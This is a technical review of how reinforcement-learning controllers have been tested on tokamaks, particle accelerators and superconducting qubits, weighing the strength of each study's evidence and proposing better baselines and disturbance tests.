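A plasma can become unstable inside even when its shape and position are correct. Its magnetic field lines normally lie on nested surfaces. In a tearing instability, the field lines on one of these surfaces break and reconnect to form magnetic islands, which let energy escape and can grow until the plasma disrupts. High pressure, slow rotation and a low safety factor near the edge make tearing more likely. ITER, the large international tokamak under construction, is due to operate under these conditions, and Seo and colleagues ran their experiments under similar ones.

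A neural network was first trained on past DIII-D discharges to predict tearing. Each phase of these discharges was labelled as stable or unstable using signals from magnetic pickup coils. From the plasma's profiles and the actuator settings, the network predicts the normalised pressure $\beta_N$ and a "tearability" $T$ 25 milliseconds later. $T$ ranges from 0 to 1, and a higher value means tearing is more likely.

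The policy trained on this predictor. It reads the electron density, electron temperature, ion rotation, safety factor and pressure at 33 positions across the plasma, and sets the total power of the heating beams and the triangularity of the plasma's upper half. The reward for each decision was

$$R=\begin{cases}\beta_N & \text{if } T<k,\\ k-T & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $k$ is the highest acceptable tearability. The policy therefore earned more for higher pressure until the predicted tearability reached the limit, when the reward dropped below zero. In each training step, the researchers chose a set of recorded profiles at random, let the policy act, and scored the predicted state 25 milliseconds later. As they describe it, the policy learned from many separate decisions and never practised running a complete simulated discharge.

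DIII-D's standard control system turned the policy's two commands into coil currents and individual beam powers. It also kept the edge safety factor near 3 and limited the torque from the beams. The paper describes two conventional discharges and four under the policy.

| Shot | Control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 193266 | Conventional, $\beta_N$ target of 1.7 | Stable |
| 193273 | Conventional, $\beta_N$ target of 2.3 | Tearing at 2.6 s, disruption at 3.1 s |
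| 193277 | Policy, $k=0.2$ | Large instability at 5.5 s, then disruption |
| 193280 | Policy, $k=0.5$ | Reached the planned end of the steady phase |
| 193281 | Policy, $k=0.7$ | Reached the planned end of the steady phase |
| 193282 | Policy, plus 1.8 MW of radio-frequency heating | Lost control of the plasma current at 3.1 s, disrupted later |

The most cautious setting, $k=0.2$, did not prevent a disruption. In shot 193277, the policy kept the tearability below 0.2 until 5 seconds. According to the post-shot analysis, the predictor could forecast the instability 300 milliseconds before the disruption, and the policy called for less beam power. But the power was already at a lower limit, which operators had set to keep the plasma in its high-confinement state. Training had not included this limit, so the policy had not learned to keep the power far enough above it to allow a later reduction.

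Seo and colleagues regard shot 193282 as evidence of robustness. They say the loss of current control during the shot was not directly related to the policy. The tearability briefly rose above its limit, and the policy quickly brought it down again. However, the edge safety factor had risen from 3 to 4, which makes tearing less likely and may have helped the policy. The shot therefore better supports the claim that the policy kept working through an unexpected event than the claim that it could cope with the same event under the original conditions.

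Shot 193280 is the main positive result. The estimated tearability stayed just below 0.5, and the pressure, added up over time, was higher than in the stable conventional shot. But the tearability estimate came from the predictor the policy was trained on, so any error the policy had learned to exploit would also appear in the later analysis. The shot also had no disruptive instability, which is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the predictor.

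The researchers also applied the policy to 1,000 sets of recorded profiles. It reduced the tearability in 98.6% of the unstable cases and raised the pressure in 90.7% of the stable ones. These outcomes also came from the predictor, so they don't show how a real plasma would respond. A 10% change in electron temperature changed the tearability by about 10% on average, and a 10% change in density changed it by about 20%, but the tearability's trend over time stayed the same.

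The conventional shots don't show how much adjusting the heating and shape from moment to moment helped. Shot 193273 had a fixed pressure target of 2.3, which may have been too high for that plasma. A conventional shot with the same average pressure as shot 193280 would have been a more useful comparison. If it had also stayed stable, a well-chosen fixed target would have been enough to keep the plasma stable.

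Seo and colleagues argue that each discharge under the policy should count as more evidence than a conventional one, because it contains many control decisions in a changing plasma. This is reasonable for judging whether the policy responds to the plasma as intended, but less persuasive for disruptions, because consecutive decisions concern nearly the same plasma and a discharge can disrupt only once.

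The paper also compares disruptions across the whole experimental session. Before the policy came into use, every shot except 193266 disrupted, and afterwards only 193277 and 193282 did. But the earlier group includes shots in which tearing began before the policy would have taken over. The later group contains only plasmas that had survived until the handover, so it would probably have had fewer disruptions even if the policy had done nothing.

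To see how large this effect can be, suppose that half of all plasmas tear before the handover time and half of the rest tear later, whatever the controller does. Of 20 conventional shots, 15 would tear. Of 20 shots scheduled for the policy, 10 would tear before it took over and 5 afterwards. Counting the 10 shots that tore early as conventional gives a tearing rate of 25 in 30 (83%) under conventional control and 5 in 10 (50%) under the policy, even though the policy has no effect. Comparing only shots that were still stable at the handover time, under either kind of control, would remove this bias.

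## Results of live trials on accelerators and quantum devices

Many of the tokamak results come from a single discharge. Trials on accelerators and quantum devices are much quicker to repeat. One adjustment takes six seconds at COSY and up to a minute on the CERN Proton Synchrotron. At KARA, researchers can disturb the beam and have a controller steady it once a second, and a qubit can be reset thousands of times per second.

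Researchers can also choose where a trial starts. On an accelerator, they can set a magnet wrong by a known amount, let a policy correct it, and then test another method on the same error. They cannot return a tokamak plasma to its state before a failed correction.

Because trials are easy to repeat, it is also practical to train on the machine itself, so a reader needs to know which runs were training and which were tests. A success rate that includes training runs understates how good the policy became. If researchers pick the best of several policies by test score, that score overstates how good the policy is.

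| Machine | Training | Live trials | Measure of success | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARES | Simulator | 22, on 9 days | Average error below 20 µm | Bayesian optimisation |
| COSY | Simulator | Not reported for the main tasks | Average error, with no pass mark | A human operator, steering magnets only |
| Proton Synchrotron | Simulator | Three months of operation; number of corrections not reported | Adjustable limits on differences between bunches | Manual tuning, without matched figures |
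| KARA | Real beam | Not reported | How fast an oscillation dies away | Commercial feedback filter |
| Superconducting qubit | Real qubit | About 180,000 resets per data point | Share of resets that miss the ground state | Fixed thresholds on the signal |

### A learned optimiser against Bayesian optimisation at ARES

Each trial at ARES sets a target position and size for the beam spot, horizontally and vertically. Kaiser and colleagues measured the error as the average difference over these four numbers,

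$$D=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\left|b_i-b_i'\right|,$$

where $b_i$ is the measured value and $b_i'$ the target. A trial reached its target if $D$ fell below 20 micrometres, which is about the resolution of the screen.

The study compared its policy, which had been trained for six million steps in simulation, with Bayesian optimisation, which needs no training in advance. After each measurement, Bayesian optimisation updates a statistical model of how the result depends on the magnet settings, then tries settings that the model predicts have a good chance of improving it.

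For the simulated comparison, Kaiser and colleagues generated 300 trials, each with a random target, incoming beam, and misalignments of the focusing magnets and screen. They drew the incoming beams and misalignments from wider ranges than they expected on the real machine. They then tested 22 of the targets on ARES.

| | Policy, simulated | Bayesian, simulated | Policy, live | Bayesian, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
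| Steps allowed | 150 | 150 | 50 | 75 |
| Median final error | 4 µm | 45 µm | 24 µm | 44 µm |
| Trials that reached the target | 88% | 12% | 41% | 10% |
| Median steps to reach it | 9 | 52 | 15 | 52.5 |

The policy finished closer to the target in 96% of simulated trials but in only 13 of the 22 live ones, a narrow margin for so few trials. Its advantage in median error was clearer.

Bayesian optimisation was allowed more steps than the policy, so the unequal limits don't explain the policy's lead and may have made it look smaller. The live times for Bayesian optimisation have a mean and median of 52.5 steps and a standard deviation of 5.5, which is consistent with two successes, at steps 47 and 58. Under the policy's limit of 50 steps, it would have reached the target only once.

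Each live trial had the same target as its simulated counterpart, but the real misalignments and incoming beam were unknown, and Kaiser and colleagues could neither set nor easily measure them. Comparing the two therefore doesn't isolate the simulator's error. But the live trials took place on nine days over an 82-day period, with bunch charges from 2.6 to 29.9 picocoulombs, and usually began with the machine as the previous experiment had left it. They therefore sample ordinary conditions better than 22 trials on one afternoon would.

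At the start of each measurement day, the team took the less usual step of centring the beam in the focusing magnets, mainly because Bayesian optimisation performs poorly if the beam leaves the screen. They estimate from further simulations that skipping this step would have made the live results 5% to 33% worse for the policy and 12% to 121% worse for Bayesian optimisation.

Bayesian optimisation did about as well on the machine as in simulation, while the policy's median error rose from 4 to 24 micrometres. Kaiser and colleagues attribute this partly to the screen, which can't resolve an error of 4 micrometres, and suggest that the policy may also have overfitted slightly to the simulator. They could have separated the two explanations by adding realistic measurement errors to the simulated trials. If the policy's median error had stayed well below 24 micrometres, the screen could not have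 accounted for the whole increase.

At least one trial also had a poor result that is not apparent from the median. The policy's final errors on the machine had a mean of 29 micrometres and a standard deviation of 48. Because errors can't be negative, at least one trial must have ended more than 100 micrometres from its target. Kaiser and colleagues report that neither method left the beam worse than at the start, but an unattended system needs a limit on bad results as well as a good median.

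The policy tested at ARES was developed after earlier ones had failed on the same accelerator. Its final weights came entirely from simulation, but experience at ARES influenced its design. The live results are therefore a little less independent of the machine than "zero-shot" suggests, and a different accelerator would be a harder test.

Human operators may be a more relevant baseline for a control room. Anzalone describes an earlier ARES study in which two experienced operators reached a slightly smaller final error than the learned policies but took about ten times as long.

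### Steering the beam at COSY

Awal and colleagues gave their policy 16 steps, or about a minute and a half, to bring the beam to a requested position and width on a fluorescent screen. The targets included the centre and edge of the screen, with widths between 2 and 5 millimetres. The average error was 0.19 millimetres in position and 0.7 millimetres in width, and the policy lost none of the incoming beam.

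The width error is large for a target of 2 millimetres, but this kind of measure usually adds the horizontal and vertical errors, in which case each was about 0.35 millimetres. Some of the error may come from the camera, whose width readings are noisy because the beam arrives in short bursts. Awal and colleagues set no pass mark and don't report the number of tasks, so the averages could hide a few failures.

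The comparison with a human operator used only the steering magnets. The policy and the operator were about equally accurate, but the policy took around 17 minutes and the operator about an hour. If each task ran to its full length, no more than about ten would fit into 17 minutes. The study has no human baseline for the harder task of adjusting the focusing magnets as well.

The task may also have been unfamiliar to the operator, which is a reason to be cautious about the threefold saving in time. COSY's operators normally tune the magnets to get as much beam as possible into the storage ring, not to put a spot at a given place on a screen.

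The policy is also eventually meant to get more beam into the ring, but the trials did not measure this. Good injection depends on the beam's position, width and angle, and the sensors could not measure the angle. Awal and colleagues acknowledge that their test targets may differ from the best settings for injection. The results support the claim that the policy can steer and shape the beam, which is necessary for better injection, but they do not show that the policy improves injection.

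### Three months on the Proton Synchrotron

Wulff and Lasheen report evidence from routine operation at CERN. In their final system, a separate network makes a rough phase correction before the two learned policies take over. In the first tests, in 2022, the optimisation reached its target in fewer than ten steps on average and matched or outperformed manual adjustment. Operators could run it on demand from 2023, and in 2025 it became a controller that monitors the beam continuously.

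By choosing the starting errors, Wulff and Lasheen could test the on-demand version outside its training range. In one example, they introduced phase errors of +5 and −10 degrees and raised the voltage by 7.5%. The system recovered three closely matching bunches, although its simulated training data covered voltage errors only up to 5%. This is a single case, and they don't report how large a voltage error the system could correct.

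The automatic controller acts only if the bunches differ by more than a set limit. One of its two measures is

$$L'_Q=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{n=1}^{3}\bigl(|\tau_n|+|I_n|\bigr),$$

where $\tau_n$ and $I_n$ describe how far the length and intensity of bunch $n$ are from the average of the three, relative to the largest. Identical bunches give zero. The other measure covers only the two outer bunches, which reveal phase errors.

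Over three months of delivering beam for the LHC, the controller typically restored good beam quality in fewer than ten adjustments, and often in one. In most measurements, the differences between bunches were well within the LHC's requirements. The limits the controller had to meet became stricter during this period.

These months are valuable because the researchers did not choose the conditions. The beam changed as it normally does, over a much longer period than any of the tokamak trials covered. But Wulff and Lasheen don't report how many times the controller acted, how often it failed to restore the beam, or how often an operator stepped in. Without those counts, readers can't calculate a failure rate from the three months of good plots.

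It is also hard to tell how much of the good beam quality was due to the controller. If the beam needs correcting only occasionally, most measurements would look good without a controller. Comparing periods with the controller on and off would help, but operators may have switched it off for reasons related to the beam. A cleaner test would be to randomly assign days to the controller or to manual tuning.

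Over the years, Wulff and Lasheen also adapted the criteria and retrained the voltage policy after it had sometimes settled on poor values. The system's record since 2023 therefore shows that the team could keep a learned system useful, but it isn't a long test of a single unchanged policy.

### Accelerator studies without a live beam

Some well-known results never involved a live beam. Anzalone describes a controller that Pang, Thulasidasan and Rybarcyk developed for the LANSCE linear accelerator, which achieved a better beam than human operators, but only in a simulator. In simulations of VEPP-5, an injection complex in Novosibirsk, researchers reached 100% transmission of an ordinary beam. For CEBAF, an American accelerator, researchers balanced heat load against equipment trips in a model built from operating records.

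St. John, Herwig and colleagues tested a controller for the Fermilab Booster in simulation and on a bench, but not in the accelerator's control loop. They trained a policy to regulate the power supply for the accelerator's magnets, using a neural network fitted to operating data as the simulator. In that simulator, the policy had about half the error of the existing PID controller. On the bench, they ran the policy on a real control chip, and it responded within a few microseconds. The evidence for better regulation therefore still comes only from the simulator. In a related study of the same power supply, Kafkes and Schram gave the risk of training on the operational system as a reason to train offline.

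### Training on the beam at KARA

The researchers at KARA trained their policy on the accelerator, but in very short runs. A strong kicker magnet pushes the stored beam sideways, and the beam then oscillates around its normal path at about 700 kHz. The policy receives the last eight position measurements, one per turn, and sets the strength of a much weaker kick. The policy needs many turns to damp the oscillation.

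*Microsecond-Latency Feedback at a Particle Accelerator by Online Reinforcement Learning on Hardware* describes policies that started with random weights and at first made the oscillation worse. The researchers limited each training run to 2,048 turns, less than a millisecond, to stop before a bad policy could lose the beam. A computer in the control room then updated the weights for the next run. A hundred updates took about four minutes, and the policy controlled the beam for only 0.076 seconds of that time.

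To compare policies, the researchers fitted the size of the oscillation with

$$A\,e^{-\lambda t},$$

where a larger damping rate $\lambda$ means that the beam settles faster. They had trained with three different reward formulas, so a measure that didn't depend on the reward was a sensible choice. The trained policies damped the beam faster than the accelerator's commercial filter in every evaluation, but the researchers don't report how many evaluations there were. They then selected the best policy for more detailed comparisons.

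A sensor elsewhere in the ring also measured the damping. The reward stopped improving visibly after about 50 updates, but this sensor showed faster damping even around update 100. This is evidence that the policy was damping the beam itself and had not merely learned to produce good readings on its own sensor.

The filter would have been a more demanding baseline if it had been retuned at each beam current. Engineers usually tune its settings by hand, and its output varies with the current, so its performance changed during the tests. The policies, however, trained on the beam in its actual condition.

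The researchers also repeated the training while the beam current fell by 20%, and the resulting policies all performed similarly. They describe this as robustness to variations in current. But each policy had trained at its own current, so the result shows only that the training procedure works at several currents. To test whether a single policy is robust, they would have to freeze one and keep using it as the current falls.

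### Resetting a qubit

A computation on a qubit should start in the ground state, but leftover heat put the qubit used by Reuer and colleagues in its excited state 1.4% of the time. In each cycle, the equipment measures the qubit with a 256-nanosecond microwave pulse, and the policy waits, flips the qubit, or stops. A further measurement after it stops provides most of the reward:

$$R=\frac{U_{\mathrm{ver}}}{\Delta U}-n\lambda.$$

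Here $U_{\mathrm{ver}}$ is the signal from the final measurement, $\Delta U$ is the difference between the average signals for the two states, $n$ is the number of cycles and $\lambda$ is the penalty per cycle. Lowering $\lambda$ leads the policy to use more cycles, which makes it more accurate.

The baseline rule was to stop if the signal was clearly on the ground-state side of a threshold, flip the qubit if it was clearly on the other side, and otherwise measure again. This rule is nearly optimal with a strong measurement pulse, so Reuer and colleagues could use it to check whether training had found a good strategy. The learned policy matched the rule, leaving about 0.18% of the resets in the wrong state after an average of 1.1 cycles. About 0.07 percentage points of this error came from the qubit warming up again before the final measurement, which the policy could not have prevented.

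The policy had an advantage with a weaker pulse, for which the signals from the two states overlapped by 25%. When it could use the two previous cycles as well as the current one, it needed fewer cycles to reach the same error than either the threshold rule or a policy without this memory. But the threshold rule had no memory either, so its comparison with the policy shows mainly that combining measurements helps. Comparing the policy with a conventional filter that also combined measurements would have been a fairer test of whether reinforcement learning added anything.

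Reuer and colleagues also started the device in an equal mixture of its three lowest energy states and let the policy swap the third state with the ground state. The policy reached an error of about 0.2% in around two cycles. Without the swap, it took significantly longer because it had to wait for the third state to decay.

The researchers trained the policy three times from scratch and tested it on separate data, with about 180,000 resets for each point on their training curves. The readout gets about 2% of individual measurements wrong, roughly ten times the error they wanted to detect, so they fitted the whole distribution of signals with one bell curve for each state instead of counting apparent failures. More repetitions make this fit more precise, but they wouldn't correct it if the true signals had a different shape.

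### Learned gates and error correction

Bukov and Marquardt's review, *Reinforcement Learning for Quantum Technology*, lists two other experiments among the field's most remarkable. In one, Baum and colleagues (2021) designed pulses for entangling gates, the operations that link qubits, on superconducting hardware. According to the review, their fidelities were an order of magnitude higher than those of the best existing pulses. Fidelity measures how close an operation comes to the intended one and can't exceed 1, so this presumably means the error was about ten times smaller.

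Sivak and colleagues (2023) worked on error correction, which spreads the information in one "logical" qubit over a larger quantum system so that the device can detect and correct errors. According to Bukov and Marquardt, the team discovered new error-correcting codes and used these in an experiment to keep a logical qubit coherent for longer.

Gate pulses and feedback policies need different evidence of robustness. Reuer and colleagues point out that earlier experiments on gate pulses did not require real-time feedback. A pulse stays the same once chosen, so repeated tests mainly reveal noise and changes in the device. A feedback policy must also choose well after rare measurement results, so a test needs enough repetitions to include them.

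A large improvement in average gate error or coherence is evidence about the device and period tested. To judge whether the improvement would last, a reader also needs to know how many devices were tested, how many times the test was repeated on each, and how much time passed between the end of training and the final test. Time matters especially for error correction because hardware has more time to drift during a long computation. Google's later experiments tested this problem by deliberately adding drift.

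### What training on the machine removes and what it leaves

A policy trained directly on the machine does not need a simulation of it, and is exposed to the real delays, noise and hardware faults, including any that nobody has identified. At KARA, for example, one of the injection magnets leaks a field that shifts the stored beam. The researchers had left this effect out of their simulation, but a policy trained on the beam with the magnet active still learned to damp the oscillation.

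The difference from simulator training is easier to see in terms of what each method maximises. If $J(\theta,\rho)$ is the expected reward for a policy with weights $\theta$ under conditions $\rho$, the two methods look for

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\rho\sim P}\left[J_{\mathrm{sim}}(\theta,\rho)\right]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_\theta\;J_{\mathrm{real}}(\theta,\rho_{\mathrm{today}}).$$

Engineers can vary the conditions in a simulator over a wide range, although the simulator may be inaccurate. Training on the real machine avoids simulation error but exposes the policy only to the machine's current conditions. The policy may fit those conditions closely and later perform worse than one trained on a range of imperfect simulations.

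Policies trained in simulation are sometimes nearly as accurate as those trained on the real machine. Anzalone describes two policies at AWAKE, one trained on the real beam and the other only in simulation. The simulation-trained policy brought the beam's path to within 2 millimetres of its target in one or two adjustments, matching the policy trained on the machine. The argument for training on the machine is stronger where simulation is slow or inaccurate, and where early mistakes do little harm.

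Drift remains a problem with either method. In another AWAKE study, policies tested weeks or months after training needed more steps or failed to reach their targets, because the relationship between the settings and the beam had changed. On the PSI cyclotron, which Haj Tahar and colleagues also trained on directly, beam losses in one setup rose over a single night.

At KARA, a change in the oscillation frequency could have a similar effect. Suppose the policy's kick takes effect $n$ turns after a measurement, and the policy has learned to allow for how far the oscillation moves on in that time. If the number of oscillations per turn then shifts by $\Delta Q$, the kick arrives at the wrong point in the cycle. For weak kicks, the damping rate changes from $\lambda_0$ to

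$$\lambda=\lambda_0\cos(2\pi n\,\Delta Q).$$

The loop's delay of 2.8 microseconds is about 7.6 turns. A shift of 0.01 oscillations per turn would reduce the damping by about 11%, and a shift of 0.02 would reduce it by about 42%. Beyond about 0.033, the kicks would make the oscillation grow. The real policy is nonlinear and uses eight measurements, so its limits may differ. The researchers note that the frequency depends on the beam current but don't give the size of the shift.

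Fast retraining is a reasonable response to drift. Reuer and colleagues suggest frequently readjusting their network, which learns from scratch in about three minutes. For a controller retrained this way, the useful evidence would be the results of many separate trainings, including the worst.

Short training also misses rare events. If a fault occurs at random about once an hour, a three-minute training session has only a 5% chance of including it. In KARA's 0.076 seconds of beam control, even a fault that occurs once a minute would have roughly a one in 800 chance of appearing. Engineers can add such faults to a simulator as often as they like, but only the faults they have thought of.

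Training on the machine also does not correct a biased sensor if the same sensor supplies the reward. Detecting the error requires an independent measurement, as with the magnetic probes on EXL-50U. KARA's researchers used such a measurement to check the damping.

### Many repetitions on one chip

A test with 180,000 resets and an error of 0.18% contains about 324 failures. If the resets are independent, the random uncertainty in the error rate is only about 0.01 percentage points. But at the 10 kHz repetition rate that Reuer and colleagues used in training, such a test takes 18 seconds, so this precision applies only to the average error of one chip over that short time.

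Other chips will have different noise, lifetimes and readout quality. Suppose their true error rates vary with a standard deviation $\sigma_d$ around an average $p$. If researchers test $D$ randomly chosen chips with $n$ resets on each, the variance of their estimate of $p$ is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_d^2}{D}+\frac{p(1-p)}{Dn}.$$

More resets reduce only the term on the right. If $\sigma_d$ is 0.1 percentage points, a test on one chip leaves an uncertainty of about 0.1 points in the average for all chips, whether it uses 180,000 resets or 180 million. Dividing 180,000 resets among ten chips would reduce the uncertainty to about 0.03 points. It would also show how much the chips differ, which a test on one chip can't do.

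A method that trains on the device would normally be trained separately for each new chip, so the fairest test would be to train a new policy on each of several chips, freeze it, and measure its error on different days. Reuer and colleagues' three training runs show some of the variation between trainings, but all three used the same transmon, a type of superconducting qubit.

The 22 trials at ARES give a much rougher estimate of average performance than 180,000 resets. But they are better evidence of how a policy performs when its machine changes in ordinary ways, because they took place on nine days with different incoming beams.

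## Disturbances applied to a running machine

The ARES trials covered nine days of ordinary changes, but Kaiser and colleagues could not control the incoming beam. In a disturbance test, engineers deliberately change something while the policy is running the machine, so they know what changed, when and by how much. The test uses the real machine rather than a simulation, and engineers can repeat it with larger and larger changes until the policy fails.

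Undisturbed runs rarely show how close a policy is to failing. Suppose the coils can recover a plasma only if it has moved less than a distance $x_{\max}$, and in 100 undisturbed discharges it never moves more than 2% of that distance. A policy that can recover the plasma from up to 5% of $x_{\max}$ and one that can recover it from up to 90% would produce similar records. If operators pushed the plasma to 10% of $x_{\max}$ in a single discharge, only the second policy would recover it.

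Tokamak engineers can measure the largest vertical drift from which a conventional controller can recover the plasma. They switch off the vertical feedback, let the plasma drift, and switch the feedback on again, increasing the drift from shot to shot until the plasma no longer recovers. The published tests of learned policies on TCV and DIII-D are less severe.

The kind of disturbance also matters. Extra heating pushes the plasma away from its target, but a push can't make a stable linear feedback loop unstable as long as the coils have enough voltage to respond. A longer delay or a stronger response can make the loop unstable even if nothing pushes the plasma. Heating also changes the loop to some extent, because it alters how the plasma responds to the coils. Even so, a policy could cope well with heavy heating but tolerate little delay.

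### Switching off a control loop on DIII-D

In DIII-D shot 201382, the policy at first shared control with the standard fast vertical loop. Operators switched the loop off 3 seconds into the discharge, and Subbotin and colleagues report that control quality stayed the same until the discharge ended. The plasma was also heated more than the one they had based the policy's training on.

This is good evidence that the policy could keep the plasma vertically stable by itself. The paper gives no growth rate for this plasma, but at the 150 Hz growth rate of TCV's moderately elongated plasma, a 1 mm displacement would grow to 10 cm in about 31 ms. Without the policy's corrections to the vertical motion, the plasma would probably have been lost soon after the loop was off.

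The test shows less about how much more disturbance the policy could have handled. Because the vertical loop acts more often than the policy, losing it should matter most when the plasma is moving fast. A harder test would push the plasma up or down after switching off the loop, first by a few millimetres and then by more.

### Heating and pellets on DIII-D

Another DIII-D policy, RL24 #2, was trained around a low-confinement plasma heated only by short 2-megawatt beam pulses. In shot 201395, Subbotin and colleagues used it to control a high-confinement plasma with a continuous 7.5 megawatts of beam heating. The policy kept control, but the plasma strayed further from its target shape and position. When operators switched off the beams at 5 seconds, the plasma returned to low confinement and the extra error disappeared.

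This result is more convincing because the disturbance was removed within the same shot. A miscalibrated sensor or a wrongly modelled coil would probably have caused an error that remained after the heating stopped. However, this is only one shot, and the paper plots the deviations but does not state their sizes.

Subbotin and colleagues also compared errors at different heating powers. The RL24 policies' errors in the plasma's shape and centre position grew with pressure. These errors were smallest without beam heating and stayed below 2 cm up to a normalised pressure of about 0.5 to 0.7. RL24 #1, which had trained around a strongly heated plasma, largely avoided the error in centre position. The X-point error did not depend on pressure, so it probably had a different cause.

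The RL25 policies performed equally well at every pressure tested. While the policies controlled the plasma, operators varied the heating power and injected pellets, small pieces of solid material (usually frozen fuel) that suddenly change the plasma's density and temperature. Neither disturbance visibly affected the position of the plasma's centre or X-point.

Of the tokamak tests, the comparison across pressures comes closest to showing how error changes with disturbance strength. It shows where RL24 began to lose accuracy. RL25's error stayed flat, which is better for the operators but does not show where the error would start to rise. The text also does not state the highest pressure at which RL25 ran.

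The pellet result is harder to interpret because the text does not give the pellets' size or number. A small effect could also be invisible in a plot. If the plasma's centre normally wanders by 0.5 cm, a 0.2 cm shift after a single pellet would go unnoticed. Averaging the position before and after each pellet would reduce the uncertainty in the shift to about 0.14 cm with 25 pellets and 0.07 cm with 100.

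### One heated and one unheated run on TCV

The two TCV shots run under the same policy, one without beam heating and one with it, can also serve as a disturbance test. In the heated shot, the normalised pressure rose to 1.12 and the plasma entered the high-confinement state. This state brings edge-localised modes, which are repeated bursts that expel heat and particles from the plasma's edge. Degrave and colleagues say their training method produces policies robust to both the heating and the bursts.

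They compared the two shots over the period before the heating began, but the pair could also show what the heating did. Let $H$ be the error in the heated shot and $U$ the error in the unheated one, each averaged before or after the time at which heating began. The effect of heating is then approximately

$$(H_{\text{after}}-H_{\text{before}})-(U_{\text{after}}-U_{\text{before}}).$$

Subtracting the second bracket removes the change in error that would have happened without heating, for instance because the target shape became harder to hold. Otherwise, a reader can't tell how much of the heated shot's 1.4 cm shape error came from heating.

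One repeat is a useful check for large problems. A policy that failed in half of all shots would have only a 25% chance of getting through two without failing. But one repeat gives a very poor estimate of ordinary variation. If the errors in the two shots differed by 0.1 cm, the estimated standard deviation between shots would be 0.07 cm, but its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.03 to 2.3 cm, assuming the errors are normally distributed.

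Repeating a shot can also help to distinguish chance errors from persistent ones. The plots comparing these two shots show a steady error in elongation, and an offset like this is unlikely to be chance if it recurs in a second shot. Degrave and colleagues suggest removing such errors by giving the policy a memory, but warn that it might then adapt too closely to the simulator.

### Injecting drift into a quantum processor

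*Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction* describes a much more controlled disturbance test. The researchers ran a surface code, which spreads one logical qubit over a grid of physical qubits, on a Willow processor and used a learning algorithm to adjust 924 control parameters. They made several of these parameters drift at once, including the amplitude and frequency of microwave pulses and the strength of the coupling in two-qubit gates. Some changed in a sudden step, some followed a sine wave and others a stroboscopic pattern.

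The researchers compared three groups of settings throughout the test. The learning algorithm kept updating the first group to follow the injected drift. The second group kept its original calibration while the drift made it out of date. The third group also kept the original calibration but had no drift injected, so the researchers could use it to measure how the processor was changing naturally. They divided the other two groups' results by the third group's, which removed most of the effect of the natural change. None of the tokamak or accelerator tests discussed so far had as good a control.

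With fixed settings, the error checks near the disturbed gates detected more errors, as the researchers expected. With learning switched on, the rate of detected errors stayed below its starting level except for brief periods when the drift was too fast. Learning also lowered the logical error rate (how often the stored information goes wrong despite correction) by an average of 24% compared with fixed settings, and made its standard deviation 2.4 times smaller.

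The headline 3.5-fold improvement in stability includes gains made after the experiment, when the researchers used the saved data to retrain the decoder, the software that works out which errors have occurred. The retraining used the logical error rate, which is generally unknown during a real computation. The 2.4-fold figure is therefore the better measure of what the learning algorithm achieved on the running processor.

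Even the live figures don't isolate the response to drift. The same learning method reduced the logical error rate by about 20% on a well-calibrated processor with no injected drift, so ordinary fine-tuning may account for much of the 24%. Reducing every error rate by the same percentage would also reduce the standard deviation. Relative to the average error rate, the spread fell by a factor of about

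$$2.4\times(1-0.24)\approx1.8.$$

This is still a clear improvement. Running the learning algorithm in the same session without injected drift would have shown how much of the gain came from following the drift.

The paper plots the size of the injected changes but does not state it in the main text, so it is difficult to compare them with natural drift. After a step in pulse amplitude, the algorithm took about 130 training rounds, or epochs, to make most of the correction. An epoch lasted between 1 and 10 minutes on this equipment, most of it overhead, so 130 epochs would take roughly 2 to 22 hours. The researchers estimate that an epoch would take about 4 seconds if learning ran during a computation, which would reduce the response time to about 9 minutes.

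### Finding the limit in simulation, and starting from failure

The Google researchers looked for the fastest drift that learning could follow, but only in simulation. They simulated a smaller surface code with 41 parameters, made all the ideal settings rise and fall together, and increased the frequency. Let $N_{\text{fixed}}$, $N_{\text{learn}}$ and $N_{\text{best}}$ be the numbers of errors reported with fixed settings, with learning, and with the best possible settings at each moment. They scored the learning algorithm by

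$$r=\frac{N_{\text{fixed}}-N_{\text{learn}}}{N_{\text{fixed}}-N_{\text{best}}}.$$

A score of 1 means learning did as well as possible, and a score below zero means leaving the settings alone would have been better. The error count for learning included errors caused by trying poor settings. When the drift went through more than about one cycle every 150 epochs, no amount of exploration gave a positive score. High-energy particles that strike the chip cause much faster changes, and the researchers conclude that their present method cannot follow these changes.

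This simulated test is a good example for other experiments to follow because it shows a level at which control stops being worthwhile. Repeating it on the processor would be slow, since one drift cycle of 150 epochs would take 2.5 to 25 hours.

In a separate experiment on the processor, the researchers spoiled all 1,582 control parameters until the logical qubit's final value was no better than a coin toss. The learning algorithm took about 1,000 epochs to return to the performance of the expert calibration. The experiment does not show whether the algorithm could recover from a larger error.

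### What the qubit-reset experiment changed

Reuer and colleagues report no deliberate change to their device while a policy was training or after it had finished. They reduced the power of the measurement pulse, but treated this as a separate task. They also flipped the qubit before some resets so that it usually started in the excited state, and the policy then needed an average of 2.2 cycles instead of 1.1. This tests a difficult starting state, but they had already monitored performance from that state during training.

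In *Realizing a deep reinforcement learning agent for real-time quantum feedback*, Reuer, Landgraf and colleagues (2023) report that with weak measurements, a policy without memory needed slightly more cycles than a simple threshold rule, although both had about the same information. They suggest one possible explanation is that the qubit's decay and warming rates drifted over the several days of measurements, but they did not investigate this.

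The researchers could have tested how sensitive the policy was to such changes by disturbing the qubit deliberately. For example, they could have frozen a policy and used the chip's frequency-control line to shift the qubit's frequency in small steps, which would gradually make the flip pulses less accurate. Measuring 180,000 resets at each of 20 frequencies would have taken only about six minutes. They could then have let the policy retrain after each shift, to test their suggestion that three-minute training allows it to keep up with drift.

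### Few live tests on accelerators

Live disturbance tests seem to be rare on accelerators. In the closest examples, researchers started the machine from wrong settings and let the policy correct them. Wulff and Lasheen did this at the CERN Proton Synchrotron with errors in two phases and the voltage, and Haj Tahar and colleagues started some tests on the PSI cyclotron from randomly disturbed settings. These tests show whether a policy can recover from a bad start, but only for settings it was designed to correct.

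Changing something outside the policy's control would be more revealing. Engineers could alter the energy or angle of the incoming beam, or hold one magnet at a fixed current while the policy kept sending it commands. ARES has five magnets and only four beam measurements to correct, so the other four magnets might sometimes be enough. A policy that had never trained with a stuck magnet could still fail by repeatedly commanding a change that didn't happen. The accounts of the trials discussed earlier, at ARES, COSY, the Proton Synchrotron, KARA and PSI, don't include a live test with a failed magnet.

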